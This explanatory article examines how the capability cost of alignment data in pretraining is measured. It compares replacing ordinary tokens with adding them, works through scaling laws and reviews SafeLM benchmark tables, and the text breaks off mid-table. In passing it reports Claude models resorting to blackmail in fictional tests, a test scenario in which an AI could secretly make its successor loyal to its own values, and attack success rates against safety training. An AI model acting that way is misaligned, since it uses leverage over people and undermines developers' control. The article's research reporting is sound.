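# Replacing tokens or adding them: how the capability cost of alignment data in pretraining is counted

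## Alignment data, token budgets and the baseline a cost is measured against

Alignment data is text that developers train a language model on to shape how it behaves, such as stories of AI systems acting well, refusals of harmful requests and reflections on moral questions. For a long time, developers used it almost entirely in the last stages of training. Several groups now also include it in pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, alongside web pages, code and mathematics.

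Alignment data can replace ordinary text that the model would otherwise have trained on in pretraining, which keeps the run the same length, or it can be added to that text, which makes the run longer and uses more compute. The choice affects which other model is a natural baseline, and a model can look worse than one baseline but no worse than another.

### Tokens, stages and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens in a corpus of web pages, or about 1.4 tokens per word. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in a large body of text from the tokens before it. The loss measures how far off the predictions were, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, to make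 the token that actually came next more probable. Tokens the model is trained to predict are called loss-carrying tokens. Nearly every token in pretraining carries loss, whereas in later training on conversations developers often exclude the user's side from the loss, so the model uses it only as context.

Pretraining text is a mixture of sources in chosen proportions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient example because it gives the whole recipe for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The team collected 9 trillion cleaned tokens from web crawls, academic PDFs and other sources, then drew a pretraining mixture of about 6 trillion tokens from that pool. A mixture can repeat favoured documents. The token budget is the total number of tokens a model trains on, including repeats.

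Midtraining comes next. For Olmo 3 it used 100 billion tokens, which the team chose to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the term has no standard definition. They use it for any phase between pretraining and post-training whose data is more specialised than the general corpus but still includes some of it. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, usually falls during this phase too; *ReMiT* (2026) describes a drop from the pretraining plateau to nearly zero. Mixing earlier training data into a later stage is called replay and is meant to limit forgetting.

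Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For Olmo 3, this meant supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model's correct answers.

The compute bill for all of this grows with the number of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues give the standard estimate. Running one token through the model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

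training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes about 2.1 × 10²² operations, and another 5 billion tokens add 1%. This estimate leaves out some smaller terms, including one that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. It is still accurate enough to treat two runs of the same model as using equal compute if they use equal numbers of tokens, and vice versa.

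### What alignment data looks like, and why it goes in early

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, had language models write millions of documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, in the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots. In one of their test scenarios an AI system has to plan the training of its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' specification, or secretly loyal to its own values. An invented news item in the style of the aligned documents might run:

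> The system had two methods available. One would have carried the system's preferences into the new model, probably without the reviewers noticing. The system chose the other, which held the new model to the published specification, and recorded its reasons in the log.

Other alignment data is rewritten from harmful web text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) turned the most harmful text into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why, and then turned those dialogues into articles of moral instruction. They rewrote milder material with added context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Such rewritten text keeps much of its source's factual content, so it is partly alignment data and partly ordinary text.

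Studies use very different amounts of alignment data. Maini and colleagues produced over 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, saw a significant drop in misaligned behaviour from 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AI systems, roughly seven thousand times less. Whether alignment data replaces other tokens or is added to them hardly matters for the token budget at the smaller scale, but matters a great deal at the larger one.

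Developers have two main reasons for not leaving alignment entirely to post-training. The first is that later fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Maini and colleagues found that their models all resisted harmful requests about equally well after safety fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics problems. After that, attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time against the model pretrained on raw web text, and 20.0% of the time against the model whose pretraining included rewritten text, refusals and moral instruction. Also tagging harmful passages during pretraining lowered the rate to about 8%.

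The second reason concerns situations that post-training never covered. Kutasov and colleagues studied why Claude models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests, and concluded that where safety training has gaps, a model tends to act on the expectations about AI it learned in pretraining. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one such test when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Training a base model on fictional stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

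Such gains may not be robust. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter of rules for dispatching trading ships. After fine-tuning on examples in which following the charter and simply seeking profit led to the same choice, the model followed the charter in 90% of the test cases where the two diverged. When the researchers replaced 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, that fell to 13%. Alignment data with a low capability cost is of little use if a little stray data can later undo its benefit, though the cost is still worth measuring.

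### The alignment tax

"Alignment tax" is the usual name for the capability a model loses because of an alignment measure, relative to a stated baseline. Some authors, including Tice and colleagues, call it the "safety tax".

The idea of an alignment tax began as a claim about development time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources, one careful and one cutting every corner. He put up for debate the proposition that the careful one would need at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, crediting Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano used it for the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants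 and one that is as competent as possible. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on the term, he also distinguished between getting developers to bear the tax and finding methods that lower it.

Researchers soon began measuring the tax in language models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) prompted their models with 4,600 words of exemplary conversations and tested the effect on other abilities. Small models got worse at tasks such as writing code, while large ones performed about as well with the prompt as without it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, the model they had fine-tuned to make it. InstructGPT scored lower on several public benchmarks, including question answering and French-to-English translation,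 but they greatly reduced the loss by mixing updates on pretraining text into the fine-tuning.

In December 2022 Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety team, distinguished three meanings of "alignment tax". Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes a performance tax, which is lost capability compared with an unaligned baseline; a development tax, which covers researchers' time, human feedback and compute; and a time-to-deployment tax, which is the delay before a sufficiently aligned model is ready. The performance tax can be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores. Leike also proposed expressing it as the extra compute the aligned model needs, when in use, to match the baseline's score. A model that must always generate two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike also gives a tax of 40% for a model that needs four attempts on a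 tenth of its tasks, but the correct figure is 30%, because such a model uses 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times the original compute. A reader pointed out this error under a LessWrong post about the essay.

In Leike's terms, the compute for extra pretraining tokens is part of the development tax. A developer who adds alignment data instead of replacing other data with it may therefore avoid a performance tax by incurring a development tax. If an experiment measures only benchmark scores, its results will reflect the avoided performance tax but leave out the added compute.

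In post-training, the baseline for the performance tax is seldom in dispute, because the developer always has a copy of the model from before safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's score on a set of general tests minus its score after safety training. The choice of tests still matters. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), one alignment method kept a 4-billion-parameter model within five points of its original score on an extraction task but badly damaged its performance on a routing task. A model trained on alignment data throughout pretraining has no earlier version without that data, so someone has to train a second model for comparison and decide what text to train it on.

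### Three comparisons

Suppose a developer has 500 billion tokens of ordinary text and 5 billion tokens of alignment data. The developer could set up the comparison in three obvious ways.

| Comparison | Model with alignment data | Baseline | Gap in total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-budget | 495 billion ordinary + 5 billion alignment | 500 billion ordinary | None |
| Added-token | 500 billion ordinary + 5 billion alignment | 500 billion ordinary | 5 billion |
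| Added-token with a length-matched control | 500 billion ordinary + 5 billion alignment | 505 billion ordinary | None |

The fixed-budget comparison suits a developer who can train on only 500 billion tokens and wants to know what the model loses if 1% of them are alignment data. The result combines two effects. One is the displacement cost, the capability lost because 5 billion ordinary tokens are missing. The other is the effect of the alignment data itself, which could be good or bad. The displacement cost also depends on which ordinary tokens are removed. An even cut removes 1% of every kind of data, but taking all 5 billion tokens from a 50-billion-token store of code removes a tenth of the code, and coding scores may then drop even though the alignment data did no harm.

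An added-token comparison removes no ordinary data, so it has no displacement cost. It tests whether a model trained on alignment data in addition to 500 billion ordinary tokens ends up worse than one trained on the 500 billion alone. This is a sensible question when the developer has compute to spare. But the model with alignment data has also had 1% more training, and it can learn some grammar and facts from alignment documents, as it can from any prose. If its scores match the baseline's, the alignment data may be harmless, or it may have done a little damage that the extra training offset. Tice and colleagues list their main models in this form, with 5 billion synthetic tokens added to 500 billion ordinary ones and a baseline trained only on the 500 billion.

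A length-matched control trains the baseline on 5 billion further tokens of ordinary text. Both models then get the same extra compute, so the comparison measures what the developer lost by using it on alignment data instead of more ordinary text. This is in effect a fixed-budget comparison at 505 billion tokens. Midtraining research uses controls of this kind. Liu and colleagues continued training their baseline on general web text for as many tokens as the other models received, and Baines and colleagues trained theirs on unrelated documents to the same length. In full pretraining, the control needs a supply of fresh ordinary text of similar quality. Without one, the baseline has to repeat old text, which may teach it less and so make the capability loss from alignment data look smaller.

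The choice of baseline can determine whether alignment data seems to help or hurt. Suppose a model trained on 500 billion ordinary tokens scores 60.0 on a benchmark, one trained on 505 billion scores 60.4, and one trained on 500 billion plus 5 billion tokens of alignment data scores 60.2. The alignment data seems to have raised the score by 0.2 points compared with the first model, but lowered it by 0.2 compared with the second. Real gaps from a 1% change in the data could easily be smaller than the difference between two runs that vary only in their random starting point, so a researcher would want several runs of each model before believing either figure. Tice and colleagues put a single run at 6.9 billion parameters at about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, and they could not afford to repeat their runs.

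## What scaling laws predict when tokens are replaced and when they are added

Let C(w, a) be the capability of a model trained on w ordinary tokens and a alignment tokens, with the model's size and the rest of the training recipe held fixed. C can be a benchmark score or any other measure on which higher is better. For a developer who has W ordinary tokens and a tokens of alignment data, the three comparisons give three taxes:

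replacement tax = C(W, 0) − C(W − a, a)

addition tax = C(W, 0) − C(W, a)

length-matched tax = C(W + a, 0) − C(W, a)

The baseline comes first each time, so a positive tax means the model with alignment data is worse.

### How the three taxes are related

The replacement tax and the addition tax share a baseline, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the two models with alignment data:

replacement tax − addition tax = C(W, a) − C(W − a, a)

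The right-hand side is what a model gains from its last *a* ordinary tokens when it also trains on the alignment data. The replacement tax is therefore the addition tax plus the value of the removed ordinary tokens. This is only subtraction, so it holds for any kind of data and any measure of capability. If the removed tokens were useful, the replacement tax is larger than the addition tax.

In the invented example from earlier, a model scores 60.0 with 500 billion ordinary tokens and 60.2 with 5 billion alignment tokens added. If a model trained on 495 billion ordinary tokens plus the same alignment data scores 59.8, the addition tax is −0.2 points, the removed tokens were worth 0.4, and the replacement tax is 0.2.

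The same replacement tax splits another way if we first remove the ordinary tokens and then put in the alignment data:

replacement tax = [C(W, 0) − C(W − a, 0)] + [C(W − a, 0) − C(W − a, a)]

The first bracket is the displacement cost, and the second is the addition tax for a slightly smaller corpus. The two splits always have the same sum, but their parts differ if alignment data changes how much the model gains from ordinary text. For example, if the alignment documents teach some of the facts in the removed text, removing that text does less damage when those documents are in the corpus.

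The formulas also confirm that a length-matched comparison is a fixed-budget comparison with a larger total token budget. If T = W + a, the length-matched tax is C(T, 0) − C(T − a, a), which is the replacement tax for a budget of T tokens.

The addition tax is zero or negative while the replacement tax is positive whenever the alignment data adds less to capability than the same number of ordinary tokens would, but does not reduce it.

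In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found this pattern with data unrelated to alignment. They trained models on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before training them on natural language. Adding the sequences to 50 or 100 million tokens of natural language lowered the models' final loss on natural text. But when the sequences took up part of a fixed compute budget, the models never did better than ones trained with the whole budget on natural language, even if that meant repeating the same text. The benefit of adding the sequences disappeared by 1 billion tokens of natural language, so the sign of an addition tax at one scale is weak evidence about its sign at another.

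### What the missing tokens cost

Scaling laws give a rough price for the removed tokens. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues popularised them for language models in 2020. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the form that most later work builds on, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained with its help:

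L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data.

The loss L is in nats. If a model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p nats, where ln is the natural logarithm, and L is the average over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats. A rise of 0.01 nats means that the model's typical probability for the right token (the geometric mean) is about 1% lower, and other small changes scale roughly in proportion.

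The constants from 2022 were inaccurate because the fitting procedure had stopped too early, as the DeepMind team later confirmed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI recovered 240 of the original data points from a figure in the DeepMind paper and fitted the law again in *Chinchilla Scaling*. The new fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

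Removing ordinary tokens changes only the last term, the data term, so the displacement cost of removing *a* tokens is B/(D − *a*)^β − B/D^β. The data term is 0.1096 nats at 500 billion tokens and 0.1100 nats with 1% fewer. The table gives the displacement cost for two budgets under the new constants and, as a check, under the unrounded 2022 constants (B = 410.7, β = 0.2849).

| Ordinary tokens at the start | Share removed | Rise in loss, 2024 refit (nats) | Rise in loss, 2022 constants (nats) |
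|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 1% | 0.00040 | 0.00055 |
| 500 billion | 10% | 0.0043 | 0.0058 |
| 1 billion | 1% | 0.0039 | 0.0032 |
| 1 billion | 10% | 0.042 | 0.034 |

The two sets of constants agree to within 40%, which is good enough for this purpose. The refit's standard error on B is 1,293, more than half of B itself. The predicted losses are much less uncertain than B is, because errors in B and β largely offset each other in fits like this.

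Still, nobody has measured a difference of 0.0004 nats here. Besiroglu and colleagues read the losses off the figure with an accuracy of only about 0.01, so the small differences come from the slope of a smooth curve fitted to much coarser data. The original runs used between 5 and 500 billion tokens, so the 1-billion rows are extrapolations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the law's recommended split of compute between parameters and tokens, but *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that the standard starting values for the fit, which the refit also used, are entirely heuristic.

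The pattern in the table arises because, when the removed share is small, the displacement cost is about β times the data term times the share. Removing ten times the share therefore makes the displacement cost about ten times larger. Going from 500 billion tokens down to 1 billion makes the data term about ten times larger, which increases the displacement cost of any given share by the same factor. The displacement cost of removing 10% of 1 billion tokens is therefore about a hundred times that of removing 1% of 500 billion.

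Small experiments can therefore badly overstate how much alignment data reduces capability in large runs. A team that trains on 1 billion tokens, 10% of them alignment data, may find a real increase in loss of 0.04 nats, but the increase should be much smaller in a run of 500 billion tokens with 1% alignment data.

Large experiments have the opposite problem, since 0.0004 nats is about 0.02% of the total loss that the law predicts for a 7-billion-parameter model, too little to detect with any ordinary benchmark. So if a 1% replacement at this scale did lower a benchmark score by several points, a general shortage of text would be an unlikely explanation. Harm from the alignment data itself, noise, or heavy losses in one small domain would be more plausible.

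### When alignment tokens also teach something general

The calculation so far assumes that alignment tokens take up part of the budget but have no effect on general capability. In that case, the addition tax is zero and the replacement tax equals the displacement cost.

We can relax the assumption by counting each alignment token as *τ* ordinary tokens, so a model trained on *w* ordinary tokens and *a* alignment tokens has an effective total of *w* + *τa*. The value of *τ* is 0 for blank pages and 1 for alignment data as instructive as ordinary text. With this effective total, the refitted law gives the following taxes for 5 billion alignment tokens and 500 billion ordinary ones. They are in nats of loss on ordinary text, and a positive number means the model with alignment data does worse.

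| Value of an alignment token (τ) | Replacement tax | Addition tax | Length-matched tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| 0 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | −0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.0004 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.0002 | −0.0006 | −0.0002 |

The replacement and addition taxes have opposite signs whenever τ is between 0 and 1. An added-token comparison without a control can only show whether τ is above zero, whereas a fixed-budget or length-matched comparison shows whether it is above one, a much harder threshold for alignment data to reach.

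Recent scaling laws use the same method for other kinds of data. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments with many languages. Their law predicts the loss in one language by counting tokens in that language fully and giving tokens in other languages a fitted weight. On multilingual mixtures, the weighted law explained 98% of the variation in loss, compared with 70% for a version that ignored the other languages.

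They also found that τ can be negative. They trained models on two languages in equal parts and counted how many tokens each model needed to match one trained on a single language. If it needed exactly twice as many, the second language had contributed nothing. On average the models needed more than twice as many, even for pairs of languages with the same script, so the second language usually hindered learning. Alignment data in English is presumably a better match for English web text than, say, Russian is, so its τ is probably higher, but it may not be positive.

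Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer a reason why extra data might hurt when nothing has been taken out. They assume that all domains share basic skills such as grammar, and that each also has rarer skills of its own. A model has room for only so many skills, and training favours those that reduce the average loss the most. In their theory the loss on domain i is roughly

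L_i ≈ c_i/x_i^b_i + A_i/(D × h_i)^a_i + E_i

where D is the total number of tokens and h_i is the domain's share of them, so D × h_i is the number of tokens from that domain. The first term depends on x_i, which measures how far the model gets through the domain's list of skills before it runs out of room. The remaining symbols are constants.

If we treat all ordinary text as a single domain, adding alignment data changes neither the number of ordinary tokens nor the second term. But it slightly lowers the share of ordinary text, so a little of the model's capacity goes to skills needed only for the alignment data. This raises the first term, so the addition tax is positive. Replacing ordinary tokens with alignment data makes both terms worse.

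If the alignment share stays at 1%, a larger token budget shrinks the part of the capability cost that comes from missing tokens, but not the part that comes from competition for model capacity. A larger model does have more capacity to share, though. Similarly, Longpre and colleagues found that adding languages to the mixture raised the loss in each language, but by less in larger models.

Dai and Zheng tested their formula on 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of 17 domains, and its predictions were off by 1.5% on average. But they derived the theory for linear regression and assumed that the specialised skills of different domains don't overlap. Stories and invented news articles about AI systems overlap a good deal with ordinary fiction and journalism, so I expect less competition than in the idealised case.

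In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) fitted a law to more than 2,000 runs that mixed a scarce kind of text, such as German or mathematics, with plentiful general text. The law gives the scarce tokens their own weight, τ, and discounts repeated passes over them. Its data term grows with the number of parameters, so removing a given number of tokens raises the loss more in a larger model, whereas in the Chinchilla law the increase is the same at every model size. This effect works in the opposite direction to the competition for model capacity, which eases as models grow. Neither study tested which effect is larger for alignment data.

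A single τ is also too simple if capability means benchmark scores. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) compared 52 open models with public training mixtures. Model size and total tokens explained only 41% of the variation between models on HumanEval, a coding test. Letting each domain have its own effect raised this to 92%. Code and mathematics helped most, while books and encyclopedia text held the scores back.

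These are correlations between existing models, but the team also tested their law by training small models on mixtures it predicted would be good or bad for particular tests. The law ranked each pair correctly. Alignment data written as stories and articles probably resembles books more than code. If so, its τ could be fairly high for reading comprehension and near zero or negative for programming.

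### What data mixing laws can predict

Data mixing laws predict loss from the proportions of different domains in the training data, so they may help a developer choose an amount of alignment data. Whether they can predict how adding tokens affects loss depends on which quantities varied in the runs used to fit them.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, kept the model size and the total number of tokens fixed and varied only the proportions. Their law for the loss on domain i is

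L_i = c_i + k_i × exp(t_i1 × r_1 + t_i2 × r_2 + …)

where r_1, r_2 and so on are the shares of the training domains, which add up to 1. The coefficient t_ij captures how domain j affects the loss on domain i, and a negative value means that it helps. The team found that most pairs of domains had little to do with each other. Some helped, as dialogue did for internet text, and some conflicted, as code and other symbolic data did with prose.

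This law can predict a replacement tax, because replacing tokens changes the proportions but not the total. It can't predict an addition tax, because every run used to fit it had a total of 500 billion tokens. Adding 5 billion alignment tokens to 500 billion ordinary ones raises the total to 505 billion.

Suppose an alignment token is found to be worth half an ordinary one in runs of 500 billion tokens. If the loss depends on the effective total w + 0.5a, where w is the number of ordinary tokens and a is the number of alignment tokens, then adding 5 billion alignment tokens lowers the loss by about 0.0002 nats. If instead the model no longer gains from longer training and only the proportions matter, the same addition raises the loss by about 0.0002 nats, because it makes the mixture slightly worse. Both possibilities give identical losses for every mixture that totals 500 billion tokens,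 so more runs at that total cannot distinguish them.

Because the mixing law was tied to one scale, Ye and colleagues fitted two curves for each mixture, one for how loss falls with more training steps and another for how it falls with model size, and then applied the law to the extrapolated losses. Using models of up to 410 million parameters trained on 30 billion tokens, they chose a mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. That model matched the default mixture's final performance in 73% of the steps. One could also use the training-step curves to estimate an addition tax, by comparing the predicted losses for a mixture with 1% alignment data at 505 billion tokens and for purely ordinary text at 500 billion.

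Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put model size, total tokens and proportions into a single formula. The simpler of their two main versions is

L = E + 1/(C_1 × h_1^γ_1 + C_2 × h_2^γ_2 + …) + A/N^α + B/D^β

where the h's are the domains' shares and the C's and γ's are fitted constants. It is the Chinchilla law with an extra term for the mixture. Because D appears in its own right, the formula covers both replacement and addition. The team fitted it on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion.

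In this version the mixture term doesn't depend on D, so replacing 1% of the data raises the predicted loss by the same amount at 1 billion tokens as at 500 billion. Under the Chinchilla law, the increase was a tenth as large at the larger scale. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes the simple version as assuming, in effect, that mixtures keep the same ranking at every scale. The team's other version lets the size and data terms depend on the mixture too, so the best mixture can change with scale. It did better on images and on mixed text and images. On text the two were close. The simple version predicted held-out losses better in five of the seven domains, but its average error was slightly higher.

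Neither group's law is precise enough to estimate the effect of small amounts of alignment data, though both are useful for choosing between 10% and 30% code. On held-out mixtures, Ye and colleagues' predictions for web text were off by 0.008 nats on average, about twenty times the loss increase from displacing 1% of the tokens in a 500-billion-token run. Shukor and colleagues' lowest error for a text domain was 0.31%, or about 0.008 nats at a loss of around 2.5 nats. They also gave every domain at least 10% of the tokens when fitting the law, so a mixture with 1% alignment data is well outside the range they tested.

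Average loss is also an imperfect measure of capability. Shukor and colleagues used their scaling law to choose data mixtures for two 7-billion-parameter models. They chose the first mixture to minimise average loss across the training domains, and the second to minimise loss on a small, high-quality set of assistant conversations. The first model had the lower average loss but scored 32% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the second scored 37%.

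### Why the better dataset depends on what is held fixed

The most direct evidence that the constraint matters comes from Ardalani, Kang and colleagues' *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026). They made 23 versions of a web corpus by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite it. They trained over 2,000 models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, and fitted a separate scaling law to each version.

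The resulting curves often crossed, so the version with the lowest loss at a small compute budget did not always have the lowest loss at a larger one. The best version for a fixed compute budget could also differ from the best version for a fixed amount of data. One reason is that a fixed compute budget lets the developer choose between a larger model and more tokens, and the best balance varied between versions. At the compute used for today's large models, the best number of tokens per parameter differed by a factor of up to 182.

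None of the 23 versions was alignment data, and some of the crossings lie far beyond the range of the runs. But the results give reason not to treat τ as a constant. A fixed τ changes only the effective number of tokens, whereas Ardalani and colleagues found that changing the data changed every part of the law, including the exponents. They also found that mixing rewritten and natural text beat using either alone, and that the best ratio changed with compute. At a fixed budget, replacing a moderate amount of natural text with rewritten text therefore improved results, but replacing all of it did worse than mixing the two. Rewritten alignment data could plausibly behave the same way, with a negative replacement tax for the first few per cent of the budget and a positive one after that.

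## Experiments that hold the total number of tokens fixed

Researchers who have replaced other text with alignment data while keeping the total number of tokens fixed report little or no loss on general benchmarks. In the largest of these experiments, though, much of the alignment data was rewritten from the harmful web pages it replaced. Removing those pages probably reduces capability less than removing code or mathematics would.

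### Labelling text instead of replacing it

In an early experiment that displaced almost no text, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. In the method that worked best overall, an automatic classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, and the team put a good or bad label in front of each one. The model learned from all the text, and the team then started its output with the good label. That output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without labels.

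The text kept every original word, and the labels were the only new tokens. If a sentence averages 25 tokens, the labels make up about 4% of the text. The labelled model did slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage. But when the team labelled lines of Python by whether they followed a style guide, the model solved fewer programming problems than one trained without labels.

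Korbak and colleagues also tried throwing out the worst documents and repeating the rest until they had trained on the same number of tokens as the other methods. For the Python models, this reduced capability more than any other method, as measured by how far a model's output was from that of a much larger code model. But it was the only method that matched ordinary training on the HumanEval coding test when each model had 100 attempts per problem. The size of the loss therefore depended on the measure of capability, even for the same training runs.

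### SafeLM and its benchmark table

Maini and colleagues replaced text on a much larger scale. Their SafeLM models have 1.7 billion parameters. The baseline trained on a raw corpus of educational web pages, programming questions and answers, mathematics, and synthetic textbooks. For the other models, the team scored web text for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5. They rewrote text scored 1 to 3 in formats such as podcasts and textbook chapters, and used text scored 4 or 5 to create refusals and moral instruction.

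The team added these interventions one after another and reported results at each step. The table gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning on school mathematics, the average over nine capability benchmarks, and four of the individual benchmark scores. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and Winogrande contains sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. All figures are percentages.

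| Pretraining text | Attack success | Average of nine benchmarks | GSM8K | TriviaQA | Winogrande | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw corpus | 38.8 | 42.8 | 7.0 | 35.2 | 57.5 | 27.4 |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 | 5.7 | 34.6 | 58.6 | 27.1 |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 33.0 | 61.2 | 28.7 |
| Plus refusals and moral instruction | 20.0 | 42.9 | 4.7 | 33.3 | 60.6 | 28.8 |

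Refusals without moral instruction gave an attack success rate of 25.1%, but the benchmark table has no separate row for that model.

The model with all three kinds of alignment data scores 0.1 points higher on average than the raw baseline, so the alignment tax is slightly negative. However, it scores 0.6 points lower on average than the model with only the rewritten text, and does worse on six of the nine benchmarks. The second comparison is a better guide to how much pure alignment data lowers capability, because rewritten web pages are partly ordinary text.

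Some individual benchmarks also change more than the averages do. Between the raw baseline and the last row, GSM8K falls by 2.3 points, a third of the original score, while Winogrande rises by 3.1. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the sampling of questions alone gives the difference between two scores a standard error of about 0.9 points. The fall is about two and a half times that, which would be fairly strong evidence of a real loss if GSM8K were the only benchmark and retraining a model never changed its score. It is only suggestive here, because there are nine benchmarks and apparently one run per model.

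Some of the benchmarks could hardly have detected a loss of capability. CommonsenseQA offers five answers to each question, so guessing scores 20%, and all four models scored between 18.8% and 20.9%. On MMLU, which offers four answers, they scored only two to four points above guessing. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models showed little of the ability these tests measure, so they had little to lose. A larger model could lose abilities that these results would not reveal.

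In the conference abstract, Maini and colleagues report that attack success fell from 38.8% to 8.4% with no loss on general tasks. The drop from 20.0% to 8.4% came from inserting a warning marker at 5% of the positions in harmful passages, but their benchmark table has no row for a model trained with this marker. The table supports the claim of no average loss for the model at 20.0%, but does not show whether adding the marker reduced performance on general tasks.

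### Whether the SafeLM runs had equal totals

The SafeLM paper describes filtering 600 billion tokens and using the same training setup for all its experiments, but it doesn't list a token total for each model. Locuslab, the research group behind the models, gives a maximum of 600 billion training tokens on its *SafeLM-1.7B* model page for the version with rewritten text, refusals and moral instruction. In locuslab's *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining*, the names of both raw-text and treated models include "600B", although the raw-text models there seem to be versions with the warning marker. The baseline and the treated models therefore very likely had equal totals, though this is not stated explicitly.

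The share of alignment data in the 600 billion tokens is less clear. The abstract says there were 100 billion tokens of synthetic safety data, while the discussion of related work mentions a synthetic dataset of 300 billion. If the team used 100 billion tokens once each, alignment data made up a sixth of the run. If those tokens taught the model nothing general, the effect would be the same as losing 100 billion ordinary tokens, which the refitted Chinchilla law from the previous section predicts would raise the loss by about 0.007 nats. An increase that small would be unlikely to show up on benchmarks like these, so we would expect an average tax near zero even if the alignment data had no general value.

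The loss was probably smaller still because the rewritten pages kept much of the information in the originals, though some may have been lost. Early versions of the team's rewriting instructions produced text that skipped important details, so the team revised the instructions to keep more of them. The TriviaQA score fell from 34.6% to 33.0% when the rewritten text was used, which is consistent with some details still being omitted.

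Some of the text replaced in SafeLM was ordinary web text. To catch as much harmful text as possible, the team ran two classifiers and used the higher score, accepting that this would flag some safe pages.

### Starting the safety data later

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same datasets to study timing. All five authors had worked on SafeLM. They again trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, this time stating a budget of 600 billion tokens for every run. Three models switched from safe-only text to a mixture with the safety interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, and a fourth, labelled 100%, trained on safe-only text throughout.

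| Start of safety data | Safe-only text first | Mixture with safety data | Average of seven benchmarks | TriviaQA | Average without TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 600 billion | 37.2 | 12.7 | 41.3 |
| 20% | 120 billion | 480 billion | 36.7 | 10.0 | 41.2 |
| 60% | 360 billion | 240 billion | 35.6 | 5.8 | 40.5 |
| 100% | 600 billion | None | 36.1 | 6.0 | 41.1 |

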